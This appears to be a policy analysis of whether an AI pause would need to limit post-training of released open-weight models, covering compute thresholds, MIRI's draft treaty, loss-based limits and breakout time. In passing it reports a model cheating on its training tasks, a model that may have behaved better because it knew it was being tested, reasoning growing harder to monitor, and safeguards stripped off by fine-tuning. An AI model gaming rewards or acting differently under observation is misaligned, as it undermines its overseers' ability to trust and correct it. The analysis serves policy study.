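People usually find the easiest gains first. OpenAI's scores at similar loss rose more slowly after its first reasoning model, and performance in the RL experiments of Khatri and colleagues levelled off towards a ceiling. One forum commenter argues that the recent speed-up came largely from RL compute catching up with pre-training compute, and that once it has caught up, RL budgets can grow only as fast as everything else. From the trend in task length, the commenter estimates that the whole effect would amount to less than one year of extra progress.

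The gains from different techniques also overlap. A model that has learned to check its own work gains less from a scaffold that prompts it to do so, and a user who already takes the best of 100 attempts gains less from RL that makes the right answer more frequent.

What the base model never learned also limits the gains. Pachocki argues that developers' methods are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from pre-training. On that view, a frozen base model gives developers a fixed amount of intelligence to draw on. Tools can fetch missing facts, but a model that has to look up every basic idea in a field will have trouble connecting those ideas.

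Continued training can add such knowledge, but it takes much more text than the original source contains. The experiment that taught a Llama model new facts from books used 350 tokens of generated text for each original token. Teaching Kimi K3 a specialist library of a billion tokens the same way would mean training twice on 350 billion generated tokens, or 700 billion in total. That would take about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $600,000 at the efficiency and chip price assumed for Cursor's training. A well-funded group could pay this for one field, but adding everything a new base model would have learned would amount to another pre-training run.

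### Reasons to expect more

A pause would remove the main reason for neglecting old models. Spending two years working on Kimi K3.1 Pro makes little commercial sense if a better model will arrive in the spring, but it would make sense if none were coming. Kaplan has warned about this incentive. According to Lorica's summary of his post, a limit on pre-training would push laboratories to get more out of RL, which has its own alignment problems, and give them time to find better training methods.

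The researchers freed by a pause would matter more than the freed chips. Moving all pre-training compute to post-training would increase post-training compute by only about an eighth, based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their compute. But researchers who had worked on new base models would bring fresh ideas, and Lambert thinks there are plenty left to find. He says the open literature on post-training has large gaps around ideas that will matter in five or more years.

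Using more compute for inference may also bring further gains. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models that improve only up to the most compute per task they used in training from models that keep improving beyond it. The second kind is more recent, and Tillman expects its limits to rise as developers get better at managing a model's context and running many agents together. If he is right, an open model that has learned to work for a day could become useful on week-long jobs, given good software and enough running time, with little or no new training on tasks of that length.

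These reasons support a long run of modest improvements more strongly than an 81-fold gain. There are probably many neglected methods, but most will help only with particular kinds of work, and the best open models already include the obvious ones. A breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, could still make any such estimate wrong, and a four-year pause would leave time for one.

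### How much compute new methods need

Researchers would have to find these methods with whatever compute the pause left them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much past researchers had needed. He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two open models with unusually detailed documentation. For each, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware in trillions of FLOP per second (an H100 does about 1,000). Four of his examples show the range.

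| Improvement | What it does | Total compute (FLOP) | Hardware (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | cuts text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | the basic design of today's language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| FlashAttention | speeds up a central calculation in that design | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | spreads training across many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

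About half of the 36 improvements would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2. That cap is so strict that eight H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would reach it in a week, at a rental cost of around $5,300. Limiting researchers to eight H100s, with no limit on running time, would also have allowed about half. Nine needed almost no computation, because they produce the same result more efficiently and a brief test is enough to check them, although some of those tests need many chips at once.

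Among improvements that needed a significant amount of compute, the total compute used to develop each one grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical improvement in 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow research, though they would still be 10 to 100 times below what frontier training used in 2025.

His totals leave out failed experiments, earlier work that the researchers built on, and most later full-scale tests, so the research took more compute than he counted. But researchers under a cap would probably learn to get by with less compute than past researchers used. The study covers only pre-training. Post-training research has often taken less compute, but Khatri and colleagues' RL experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running eight chips for over five years.

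Counting each improvement equally hides how much each one contributed. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, written by a member of a University of Chicago team, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Others, such as the Transformer, did not, but their benefits appeared mostly in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from the MIT group FutureTech, accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency over about a decade. Nearly 90 per cent of that gain, on a logarithmic scale, came from changes that help more as training runs grow. The largest was the move from an older design to the Transformer. According to the group's summary, apparent algorithmic progress may largely be the result of more compute.

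The 59 per cent in the earlier estimate is probably too high, because developers who can't make bigger runs also lose some of the benefit of new algorithms. Davidson illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in one year, and the next year uses new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. But at the original 10²⁵ FLOP, the new algorithms only match the old ones at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a 2.5-fold gain.

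Davidson thinks this correction is small in practice because AI companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs grow little in that time. The correction is probably larger for the 3-fold figure that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, which is based on a much longer period. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls the same evidence a moderate reason to think that restricting algorithms without restricting compute would fail.

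### AI systems that do the research

All these estimates assume that research continues at roughly its past speed. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from these figures that AI alone has made progress there about 1.7 times as fast.

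If post-training on a frozen base sped up as much, its 3-fold yearly gain would become about 6.5-fold. A year of pause would then bring half the progress of an ordinary year from before AI did much of the work, rather than 30 per cent. The pause would still prevent the same share of progress, because the forbidden work would have sped up too, but anyone hoping to use the time to prepare would face more change.

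The acceleration might also sustain itself, because better AI does more research, which produces better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that this loop continues only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the resulting performance. If one generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation improves its successor only 1.5-fold, progress slows after a brief jump. They put the chance of lasting acceleration from software alone at roughly even.

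*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) examines whether the loop could accelerate with compute held fixed, which is close to the situation in a pause. Progress at Anthropic doubled in speed although its training compute did not start growing faster. This is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra research labour hardly helps unless compute grows faster, but the compute needed for experiments could still cap the speed-up at several times the present pace. Davidson also thinks progress might be much slower if training runs could not grow at all. He thinks the new evidence favours acceleration but doesn't settle the question.

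### Whether the existing bases are good enough

The most worrying possibility is that automating AI research requires no new base model. Larsen and colleagues, from the AI Futures Project, think post-training on existing base models could plausibly produce a "superhuman AI researcher" relatively efficiently, and that it could then most likely build smarter systems despite a limit on pretraining loss. Lifland and colleagues, from the same group, consider this milestone reached when a company would rather keep its AI researchers and dismiss all the humans than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They expect this sometime in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

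That date assumes continued pre-training. One of their simpler methods, extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, gives the end of 2027, a little over a year after they wrote. If the milestone is one year of ordinary progress away and post-training supplies 30 per cent of that progress, reaching it on a frozen base would take about 3.4 years, close to the forum researcher's claim of four. A two-year pause might then end before anyone reached the milestone. This calculation assumes the 30 per cent rate stays constant. Diminishing returns would lengthen the wait, while further automation of research would shorten it.

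Nearly all the evidence behind these forecasts comes from Anthropic, which has unreleased models with much lower loss than the ones it sells, and many chips for the AI's experiments. "Existing base models" in this argument therefore means the best closed ones. The claim is much less certain to hold for models the public can download.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores about as high on Artificial Analysis's index as Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in the late summer of 2026, so it may be able to help with research in some of the same ways. But on Amazon's private tasks, which resemble unfamiliar professional work more than a public benchmark does, Kimi K3.1 Pro was nearly 27 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Smaller open models seem much further behind. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, scored very low on programming tasks with language-model weights, and those tasks are close to actual AI research.

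By the same rough arithmetic, an open model that starts three months further back would need about 4.2 years instead of 3.4. The public lag also understates how far open models trail the labs' unreleased models, and most holders of downloaded weights lack a lab's chips and staff. They seem unlikely to develop a superhuman AI researcher during a pause of two or three years unless they get the methods from someone else.

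If a closed laboratory automated its research during the pause, it could find cheaper ways to improve weak models as well as strong ones, and any methods that were published or leaked would work on weights that are already public. The laboratory's own weights could also be leaked or stolen. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon built a system that could automate AI research, China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the model itself.

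## Which pause designs limit post-training

Whether a pause would stop any of this work depends on what the rule counts. The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, asked laboratories to stop "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Read literally, this covers post-training, since a company that used RL to improve GPT-4 would have been training a more powerful system. But the letter gave no measure of power, and nobody can predict exactly how capable a model will be before training it. Later designs count something an inspector could check, usually compute or pretraining loss, and they differ greatly in how they treat post-training.

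### Limits on compute

The rules that governments were preparing in early 2025 largely assumed that better models would come from bigger pre-training runs, as Caputo (2025) noted in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, although developers were by then turning to reasoning at inference. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. They impose safety duties and don't pause anything, but a pause could easily use the same threshold, and it would then stop very little. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier with every run at or below 10²⁶ FLOP, even with no limit on the pace of its research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

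A much stricter and more detailed design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty contains three limits.

| Type of run | Compute | Rule |
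|---|---|---|
| Any training run | above 10²⁴ FLOP | banned |
| Post-training of an existing model | above 10²³ FLOP | banned |
| Any training run | above 10²² FLOP | needs approval and monitoring |

A developer would have to show inspectors all its code and data and estimate the compute before starting a run above 10²² FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques from an approved list. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission.

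The draft limits post-training separately because model weights have already been released. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many were public. Scher and colleagues accept that governments can't stop people from using these weights, but think governments can stop large modifications. One of their precedents, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, made naval powers scrap dozens of large warships to get under its limits, but nobody can scrap published weights.

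The draft also counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, whatever the developer calls it. Moonshot's work on Kimi K2.5 would therefore count as post-training whether it was "continued" or "joint" pre-training. At 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that run would have been 29 times the limit. Using low-precision arithmetic wouldn't lower the total, because inspectors would count either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever was higher.

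### Testing the 10²³ line on R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero makes a good test, because its RL changed a base model dramatically and DeepSeek published the chip time. The run took 101,000 hours on H800 chips, which have the same peak 16-bit speed as the H100, about 989 trillion FLOP per second. If the chips had run at that speed throughout, the total would be

101,000 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ = 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP

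Chips never run at full speed for a whole run, and whether the run falls above or below the limit depends on the share of peak speed they reached.

| Share of peak speed | Total compute | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 × 10²³ | banned |
| 28% | 1.0 × 10²³ | on the line |
| 20% | 7.2 × 10²² | allowed with approval |
| 5% | 1.8 × 10²² | allowed with approval |

Khatri and colleagues estimate that the run took 3.75 per cent as much compute as pre-training, which supports the upper rows. Scher and colleagues put the pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 3.75 per cent of that is 1.1 × 10²³, just over the limit. But this assumes that RL used the chips as efficiently as pre-training did. It probably didn't, because chips spend much of an RL run generating attempts one token at a time, which leaves most of their arithmetic capacity idle.

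Counting the operations directly gives a much lower figure. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. Suppose they averaged 10,000 tokens, and that each token took 2 FLOP per active parameter to write and 6 to learn from. With 37 billion active parameters, the total is

5.3 × 10⁶ × 10⁴ × 8 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ = 1.6 × 10²² FLOP

Even if the attempts were twice as long, the run would have used only a third of the permitted compute. The draft defines FLOP by the number of operations performed, so an inspector should probably prefer this method. Under it, DeepSeek could have trained R1-Zero legally if the inspectors had approved.

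Other early reasoning models would have been near the 10²³ FLOP limit. *How Well Does RL Scale?* estimates that RL added about 1 per cent to the training compute of the first of these models. For a base model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 10²³ FLOP. The limit might therefore have allowed much of the largest post-training gain so far.

The best open models of December 2026 have already had that gain, so what matters now is what else fits under the limit.

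| Run | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training Qwen3.8-27B on 4 billion tokens from a stronger model | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | no approval needed |
| Teaching Kimi K3 a specialist library of a billion tokens | 4.4 × 10²³ | banned |
| Cursor's training of Composer 2.5 | 3 × 10²⁵ | banned |

The 10²³ FLOP limit would clearly stop another Composer 2.5, which was about 300 times over it. It would still allow RL on narrow skills and most distillation. On Kimi K3, 10²³ FLOP is enough for about 120 billion tokens of RL, which allows 12 million attempts at problems that take 10,000 tokens each, but only 120,000 attempts at long jobs that take a million. So the limit most restricts training a big model to do long, complicated work, and hardly affects training it on one kind of short, checkable task.

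Price would not stop many people from reaching the limit. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 GPU-hours on H100s, which would cost $140,000 at the rental price DeepSeek assumed.

### Sixteen chips for ten weeks

The draft would require every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be housed in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor it. Smaller clusters could stay in private hands. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at full speed would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

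| Total compute | At full speed | At 40% of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 1 week | 2.6 weeks |
| 10²³ FLOP | 10 weeks | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 5 years |

The chip rule does a lot to enforce the compute limit on new training, since few people would run a secret cluster for five years to produce a model worse than one they could download. It does much less to enforce the limit on post-training, because the owner of a legal, unmonitored cluster could exceed that limit in about half a year and inspectors would have no routine way of knowing.

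Lowering the limit would not solve this. A ceiling of 10²² would cover R1-Zero even by the direct count, but a private cluster could exceed that limit in under three weeks. To enforce it, governments would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips, and they would begin to restrict hobbyists and ordinary businesses. Scher and colleagues chose their thresholds partly to avoid that.

The chip rule has the useful side effect of slowing unmonitored training of the largest open models. A cluster also needs monitoring if its chips hold more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, and Kimi K3 needs about 1,680 gigabytes just to run. Anyone training it on an unmonitored cluster would have to keep part of the model in ordinary system memory, which is slow. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Amazon's Ergo are small enough to fit in an unmonitored cluster's chip memory if their owner trains them with LoRA.

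Owners of small clusters could also pool their chips. Ten groups with 16 chips each could do in one week what would take one group ten weeks. The draft counts chips that share a job as a single cluster, however far apart they are, so pooling them without monitoring would be illegal. But it would be hard to detect, because RL needs little communication between sites, as was the case in Cursor's training.

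### Whether successive runs should add up

All three limits apply to single runs, and the draft has no rule for adding runs together. A developer could train a released model with 9 × 10²² FLOP, save the weights, and start another run from them. With approval, ten such runs would add up to nearly 10²⁴ FLOP of post-training. A developer who kept each run just below 10²² FLOP wouldn't have to report any of them. Post-training is easy to split into separate runs because developers already alternate fine-tuning with RL and save the weights along the way.

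A pause could limit post-training by capping a model's cumulative training compute, but the count would have to start from zero on the day the agreement took effect. California's SB 53 counts the original training and any later fine-tuning or RL by the developer toward its 10²⁶ threshold. If the agreement also counted the original training, a $20 LoRA run on one of the strongest open models would be illegal, because those models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train.

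Inspectors could track that sum fairly easily within one company, but it is much harder to track when models pass between strangers. One person fine-tunes a Qwen model and publishes it, another adds some RL, and a third downloads the result. The weights contain no record of their training, so the third person has no reliable way of knowing how much compute the first two used.

Models with several parents are even harder to handle. Ten groups could each train a specialist from the same base, each staying under the limit, and then distill all ten into one student. If the rule counts only the student's own compute, it is easy to avoid. If it also counts the teachers' compute, then nearly any model trained on internet text would have other models' compute added to its total, because so much of that text now comes from other models.

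The draft might also leave some compute uncounted. It defines a training run as a process that changes a model's parameters, which in RL plainly includes generating the attempts. But a developer could have a model write millions of solutions, call that inference, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on them in a run too small to report. A workable rule would have to count the compute used to produce training data, at least when the developer produced the data for training.

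Adding up each facility's post-training compute over a year would probably work better than tracing every model's ancestry. Inspectors could do this wherever they already monitor the chips. Elsewhere, the 16-chip rule limits yearly compute, since a 16-chip cluster running at 40 per cent of peak speed can perform about 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year. This leaves a real gap, because every owner of a small cluster could use twice the single-run limit each year, but that is still less than a hundredth of the compute Composer 2.5 took.

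### A limit on pretraining loss

A compute limit also weakens as methods improve, because the same number of operations produces a better model each year. Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 avoids this by measuring the base model itself. He asks developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would promise not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet some concrete milestone. One example he gives of a milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning.

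Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. OpenAI's best internal model had reached 0.732 in November. At the rate METR found for 2026, about 0.156 a year, OpenAI would take two and a half months to get from 0.732 to 0.70 and four months to get to 0.68. "We must establish a stopping point," Pachocki told MIT Technology Review, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

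Post-training falls almost entirely outside this limit. Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the idea: it does not cover advances outside pre-training, laboratories are hard to compare, it is not linked to tests that people could act on, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, asked whether OpenAI really meant to allow all post-training. Davidmanheim agreed that limiting pre-training alone is not enough, and would start by stopping all training until developers have agreed on rules.

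The two companies' losses can't be compared directly. Anthropic's published losses run from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.225 for its internal model of November 2026. If both companies adopted a minimum loss of 0.70, Anthropic's first chatbot would already have broken it. The companies' different test texts explain part of the gap, and Anthropic's tokenizer, which cuts text into more pieces, explains some of the rest. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily fix the problem by building one test set for everyone.

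No adjustment would make the loss limit work on models that are already public. Developers would adopt it voluntarily, so it would not bind Cursor, a criminal group or anyone else who has downloaded a copy. Turning it into law would change little, because RL, tools and longer reasoning don't lower a released base model's loss. Someone could work on Kimi K3.1 Pro for years using these methods without bringing it closer to the limit. Only continued pre-training would lower the loss, and someone who did that in private would be unlikely to report the result.

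### Kaplan's case against a limit on loss alone

Kaplan favors loss as a research tool and an early warning, but sees three problems with using it as a limit. One is that it can block a less capable model and allow a more capable one, as a limit of 0.89 in early 2025 would have done with GPT-4.5 and o3, respectively.

Developers could also make their loss look worse than it should be by changing how training winds down, training towards an extra objective, or letting the format of the test text drift away from that of the training data. They would lose almost nothing by doing so, because these changes need not harm the finished product and customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, a company that wanted to look weak on a broad capability index would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

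Larsen and colleagues make the same point with a deliberately silly example. A model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, and could briefly train the model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They would have more trouble with a company that changed its tokenizer or trained for something other than predicting the next token, because the company might have honest reasons for either change.

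The remaining objection, which matters most for post-training, is that a cap on pre-training would push laboratories towards RL. Kaplan expects laboratories to apply far more RL to smaller, cheaper base models. They might even slip ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. The Rupture Brief quotes a warning that this "may be a more dangerous path."

As evidence, Kaplan published audit scores for four Claude models that went into post-training at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misbehaviour. Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest base, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, which has the strongest base, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison varies the base, not the amount of RL, so it gives some reason to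 think that a better base makes a better-behaved model, but it can't show that more RL on the same base makes a model behave worse.

Kaplan draws on Anthropic's experience. The company trains its models in thousands of RL environments, and a poorly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. Kaplan links some recent incidents to faulty environments. Composer 2.5 cheated on its training tasks, which shows at least that this kind of failure can happen.

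Evidence also supports OpenAI's opposite worry, that models can do more without writing down their reasoning as loss falls, which makes them harder to monitor. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the monitoring models will improve too, and thinks capping pre-training while leaving RL free is riskier.

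People who hold released weights are already in the position Kaplan fears. They can't get a better base model, so they can improve the one they have only through RL, fine-tuning and software. Most of them also have fewer people checking for broken rewards than Anthropic does.

Kaplan would keep loss as a warning sign and add measures of the finished model: a broad capability index, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check unreleased models. A limit on the finished model's score would have caught o3, because the score reflects everything the developer did to the model. But such a limit works only if someone tests the model, and nobody tests a private copy that a stranger has been improving.

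### Overhang

Larsen and colleagues support Pachocki's limit, even in its simplest form, though they would prefer other ways of slowing down. They think post-training alone might be enough to automate AI research. They also worry about overhang, the unused progress that builds up during a pause and that developers can apply quickly once it ends.

Under a limit on loss, researchers could keep finding better ways to pre-train models but couldn't use them at the frontier. After two years, the first company to break the limit, or the first to train after governments lifted it, could make up most of the lost progress in a single run. Anyone who had stolen the methods could do the same without waiting for the limit to end.

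If a pause leaves post-training free, fewer unused discoveries pile up, because developers use some of them as they make them. A rule like MIRI's, which limits post-training too, holds back more while it lasts, but new RL methods that need more compute than the limit allows would pile up along with the pre-training ones. This is one argument for the research restrictions also in the MIRI draft. Few methods for small runs on released models would pile up under either design, since anyone with a copy could try a new method the day it appeared.

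Larsen and colleagues think a limit can still be useful despite overhang. A pause gives people more time, and it is counterproductive only if the later burst does more harm than the delay did good. Governments might also lift the limit gradually, or never. Other ways of slowing down have the same problem. A company that moves chips from capabilities research to safety can move them back, and one that delays its releases has finished models ready to release.

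A weak limit could also take the place of a better one if politicians or companies decided that it was enough. Larsen and colleagues instead expect a first standard to give people something to extend to post-training later. They would be much keener on the proposal if it also restricted research into pre-training methods.

### What the companies paused in 2026

The two leading American laboratories have paused different stages of their own work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would stop some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to the Axios report *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. In September it went further and stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates this second pause from 20 September to 1 October. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, later wrote that it came "at a real competitive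 cost to OpenAI".

Anthropic put off pre-training instead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive from the end of November, sets out voluntary steps by the company. 机器之心 reports that these include delaying pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to make time for alignment research and for protecting its weights from theft.

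Four days later, Kaplan published the warning that a cap on pre-training alone would push laboratories towards RL. A six-week delay is too short to change a company's research strategy in that way, but the two documents show how hard it is to choose a single stage of training to pause. Pausing RL, as OpenAI did in August, stops the work with the most obvious alignment problems but still allows developers to build better base models. Delaying pre-training postpones the next base model but leaves developers free to post-train the current ones further.

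Both companies were pausing work on closed models they controlled, so they could stop the training jobs without a definition of post-training that would hold up in a treaty. The pauses bound no one else, and anyone improving Kimi or Qwen models could continue during them.

### Setting the limit by breakout time

One proposal from September 2026 would set a pause's limit by breakout time instead of a fixed level of compute, loss or test scores. Breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from permitted models to dangerous ones. The proposal borrows this approach from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. It counts a model as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or help someone carry out an attack with biological weapons.

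This design covers post-training automatically. If a team could reach the dangerous level by applying RL to a permitted model, the time this would take is the breakout time, however the work is labeled. The design also accounts for the help that existing models, especially those most of the way to being dangerous, can give researchers in building the next one. Uranium enrichment has no similar effect, since having half a bomb's worth doesn't speed up enriching the rest.

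The proposal aims for an estimated breakout time of two to three years, which would leave governments about one year to notice and react even if the estimate is badly wrong. Its author thinks AI is only one or two years from full self-improvement at the current pace, and therefore proposes destroying the weights of some leading closed models, including GPT-6 and Fable 5.1. Destroying weights can't move the starting point for a breakout back further than the best open model, because that model's weights are already released and can't all be destroyed.

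Open models might already be close to the target's limit. Getting from the best open model to a superhuman AI researcher would take a team roughly 4.2 years if post-training continues at 30 per cent of the ordinary pace of progress, which leaves a comfortable margin. If AI systems speed the work up to half the ordinary pace, the team would need 2.5 years, or two if it starts from stolen closed weights. These estimates also assume that the team does no secret pre-training, which would shorten them.

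Nobody can measure breakout time for AI with any precision. Inspectors could calculate nuclear breakout time from a stock of uranium and a number of centrifuges, but for AI it depends on methods that people haven't invented yet, and changing one uncertain rate shifts the figures above by years. For AI help with biological weapons, there isn't even a rough estimate of breakout time.

Under the proposal, the authority in charge would keep adjusting its limits. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, it could order the destruction of the strongest permitted model and fall back to the previous one. If someone published weights above the permitted level, it could reduce the number of chips that any one group may own. Only the chip reduction would work for models that are already public. If a new method made post-training twice as efficient, everyone with a copy could use it, and the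 authority would have to cut their computing power by about half to restore the old breakout time.

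## Whether running and deploying existing models must also be limited

Even a strict limit on training leaves people free to run the models they already have. Governments could try to restrict that too, through rules on use, on the companies that provide AI, or on the chips that run it.

### Why two designs leave use alone

Barnett and Scher et al. would both let people keep running existing models, mainly because they judge those models not to be catastrophically dangerous. They also want a pause to be bearable. Barnett expects the burden of restraint to grow as businesses, armies and private users come to depend on AI, and letting them keep the models they already use reduces that burden.

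Letting people keep running existing models could preserve a great deal of economic benefit. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (2025), quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" even if nobody trained a bigger one. Webb assumed people could keep fine-tuning those models, so a pause that also limited post-training would preserve somewhat less.

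The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let members run existing models freely, which also gives countries a reason to join. Members could keep AI chips and buy new ones under supervision, while sales to other countries would normally be refused. Free use also makes inspection easier. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors can tell the two apart by the hardware, but to separate harmless from harmful inference they would have to look at what people ask the models.

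Ordinary users would lose almost nothing under this arrangement. Chatbots and coding assistants would keep working, though a firm with more than 16 H100s might have to move the chips to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. But longer reasoning, repeated attempts, scaffolds and instruction files would keep improving what existing models can do.

### Barnett's condition

The permission depends on no catastrophically dangerous model existing. Barnett counts a model as one if it meets any of four criteria:

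- It can directly cause catastrophic harm.
- It can substantially help to develop a system that could.
- Someone could modify it so that it can cause such harm.
- Someone could modify it so that it can help to develop such a system.

If such a model existed, governments would have to monitor inference. They could look for forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons or doing AI research, or check that chips ran only approved models. They would also have to bring small clusters into monitored facilities.

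Under the last two criteria, possible improvements to a released model count before anyone has made them, but Barnett doesn't specify how much modification to consider. With unlimited computing power, someone could continue pre-training almost any model until it became a different one, so every base model would qualify and free use would end at once. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers who test models ask a more useful question, which is what someone with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. In a pause like MIRI's, a sensible limit is whatever someone could do without inspectors noticing. For one owner of 16 H100s, that is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP of training a year, plus any amount of work on scaffolds.

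That budget is enough for RL on a narrow, checkable skill such as breaking into software. A released model's refusals would not prevent this, since Aguirre points out that anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards by further training, and that a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B without safeguards leaked before the official release. Only tests on deliberately modified open models could show whether such a model could cause a catastrophe or just many expensive break-ins. The same training would help less with biological weapons, because no program can check whether the model's designs would work.

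For AI research, the answer depends on which wording of the criteria is used. If "substantially" helping is enough, the best closed models probably qualify already, since METR's figures imply that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Elsewhere in the paper, Barnett uses stricter wording, under which a model must automate research well enough to lead to a dangerous successor. The rough estimate for getting from the best open model to a superhuman AI researcher was 4.2 years, or 2.5 if AI sped up the work. An open model could therefore fall short of the stricter criterion when a long pause begins but meet it before the pause ends.

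Someone would have to keep retesting old models. Scher and colleagues partly provide for this. The technical body in the treaty they propose could evaluate models made in declared training runs, and they want it to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much better. But Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't come from a declared run, so governments would have to let the body evaluate published models too.

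Once a model is public, even a prompt warning would come too late to control it. Barnett thinks a dangerous model could very likely run on an unmonitored cluster. Kimi K3.1 Pro is slightly too big for the chip memory that MIRI's draft allows such a cluster, but it could still run there if the owner accepted slower answers.

For open models, the condition is more useful as a limit on new releases than on use. A release ban could stop MiniMax from publishing M4, for instance, and would keep the best open base where it was when the pause began. Aguirre would give open models no exemption from safety rules and have regulators assume that people will remove any safeguard they can. He would also require highly capable, general and autonomous models to have an unremovable kill switch before deployment. No downloadable model can meet that requirement, so it amounts to a ban on releasing such models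 openly.

Under a release ban, users would lose future models that they could run privately and cheaply, and they would depend more on a few companies. Aguirre acknowledges this tension between spreading power and keeping control, though he doubts that open models do much to spread power. The ban would not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

### Governing more than the model

A developer can test a model thoroughly before release and still miss what other people will later do with it. Goemans and colleagues call improvements that don't come from pre-training or standard post-training "non-model gains" and divide them into three types. Two of these are inference gain, which comes from spending more computation on each task, and systems gain, which comes from scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning for a narrow use.

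Asset gain comes from giving a model something its developer and testers don't have. This could be a government's expertise in nuclear physics, a list of undisclosed software flaws, data on unpublished pathogens, or special hardware. The gain is hard to estimate because outsiders can't test with secret material. It is also available to fewer people than the other gains, since few organisations hold such assets. Many of the holders are governments, so some of the states enforcing a pause could also be improving released models in ways nobody else could.

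Goemans and colleagues would keep testing models but add rules for the people and organisations around those models. Only some of these rules would apply to someone running open weights on their own hardware.

| Proposal | What it would involve | Effect on a private user of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| System governance | Companies that make a model much more capable test their products and limit misuse | None, unless the user offers a product to others |
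| Entity governance | AI organisations keep safety staff and reporting channels, and some may need a licence | Very little |
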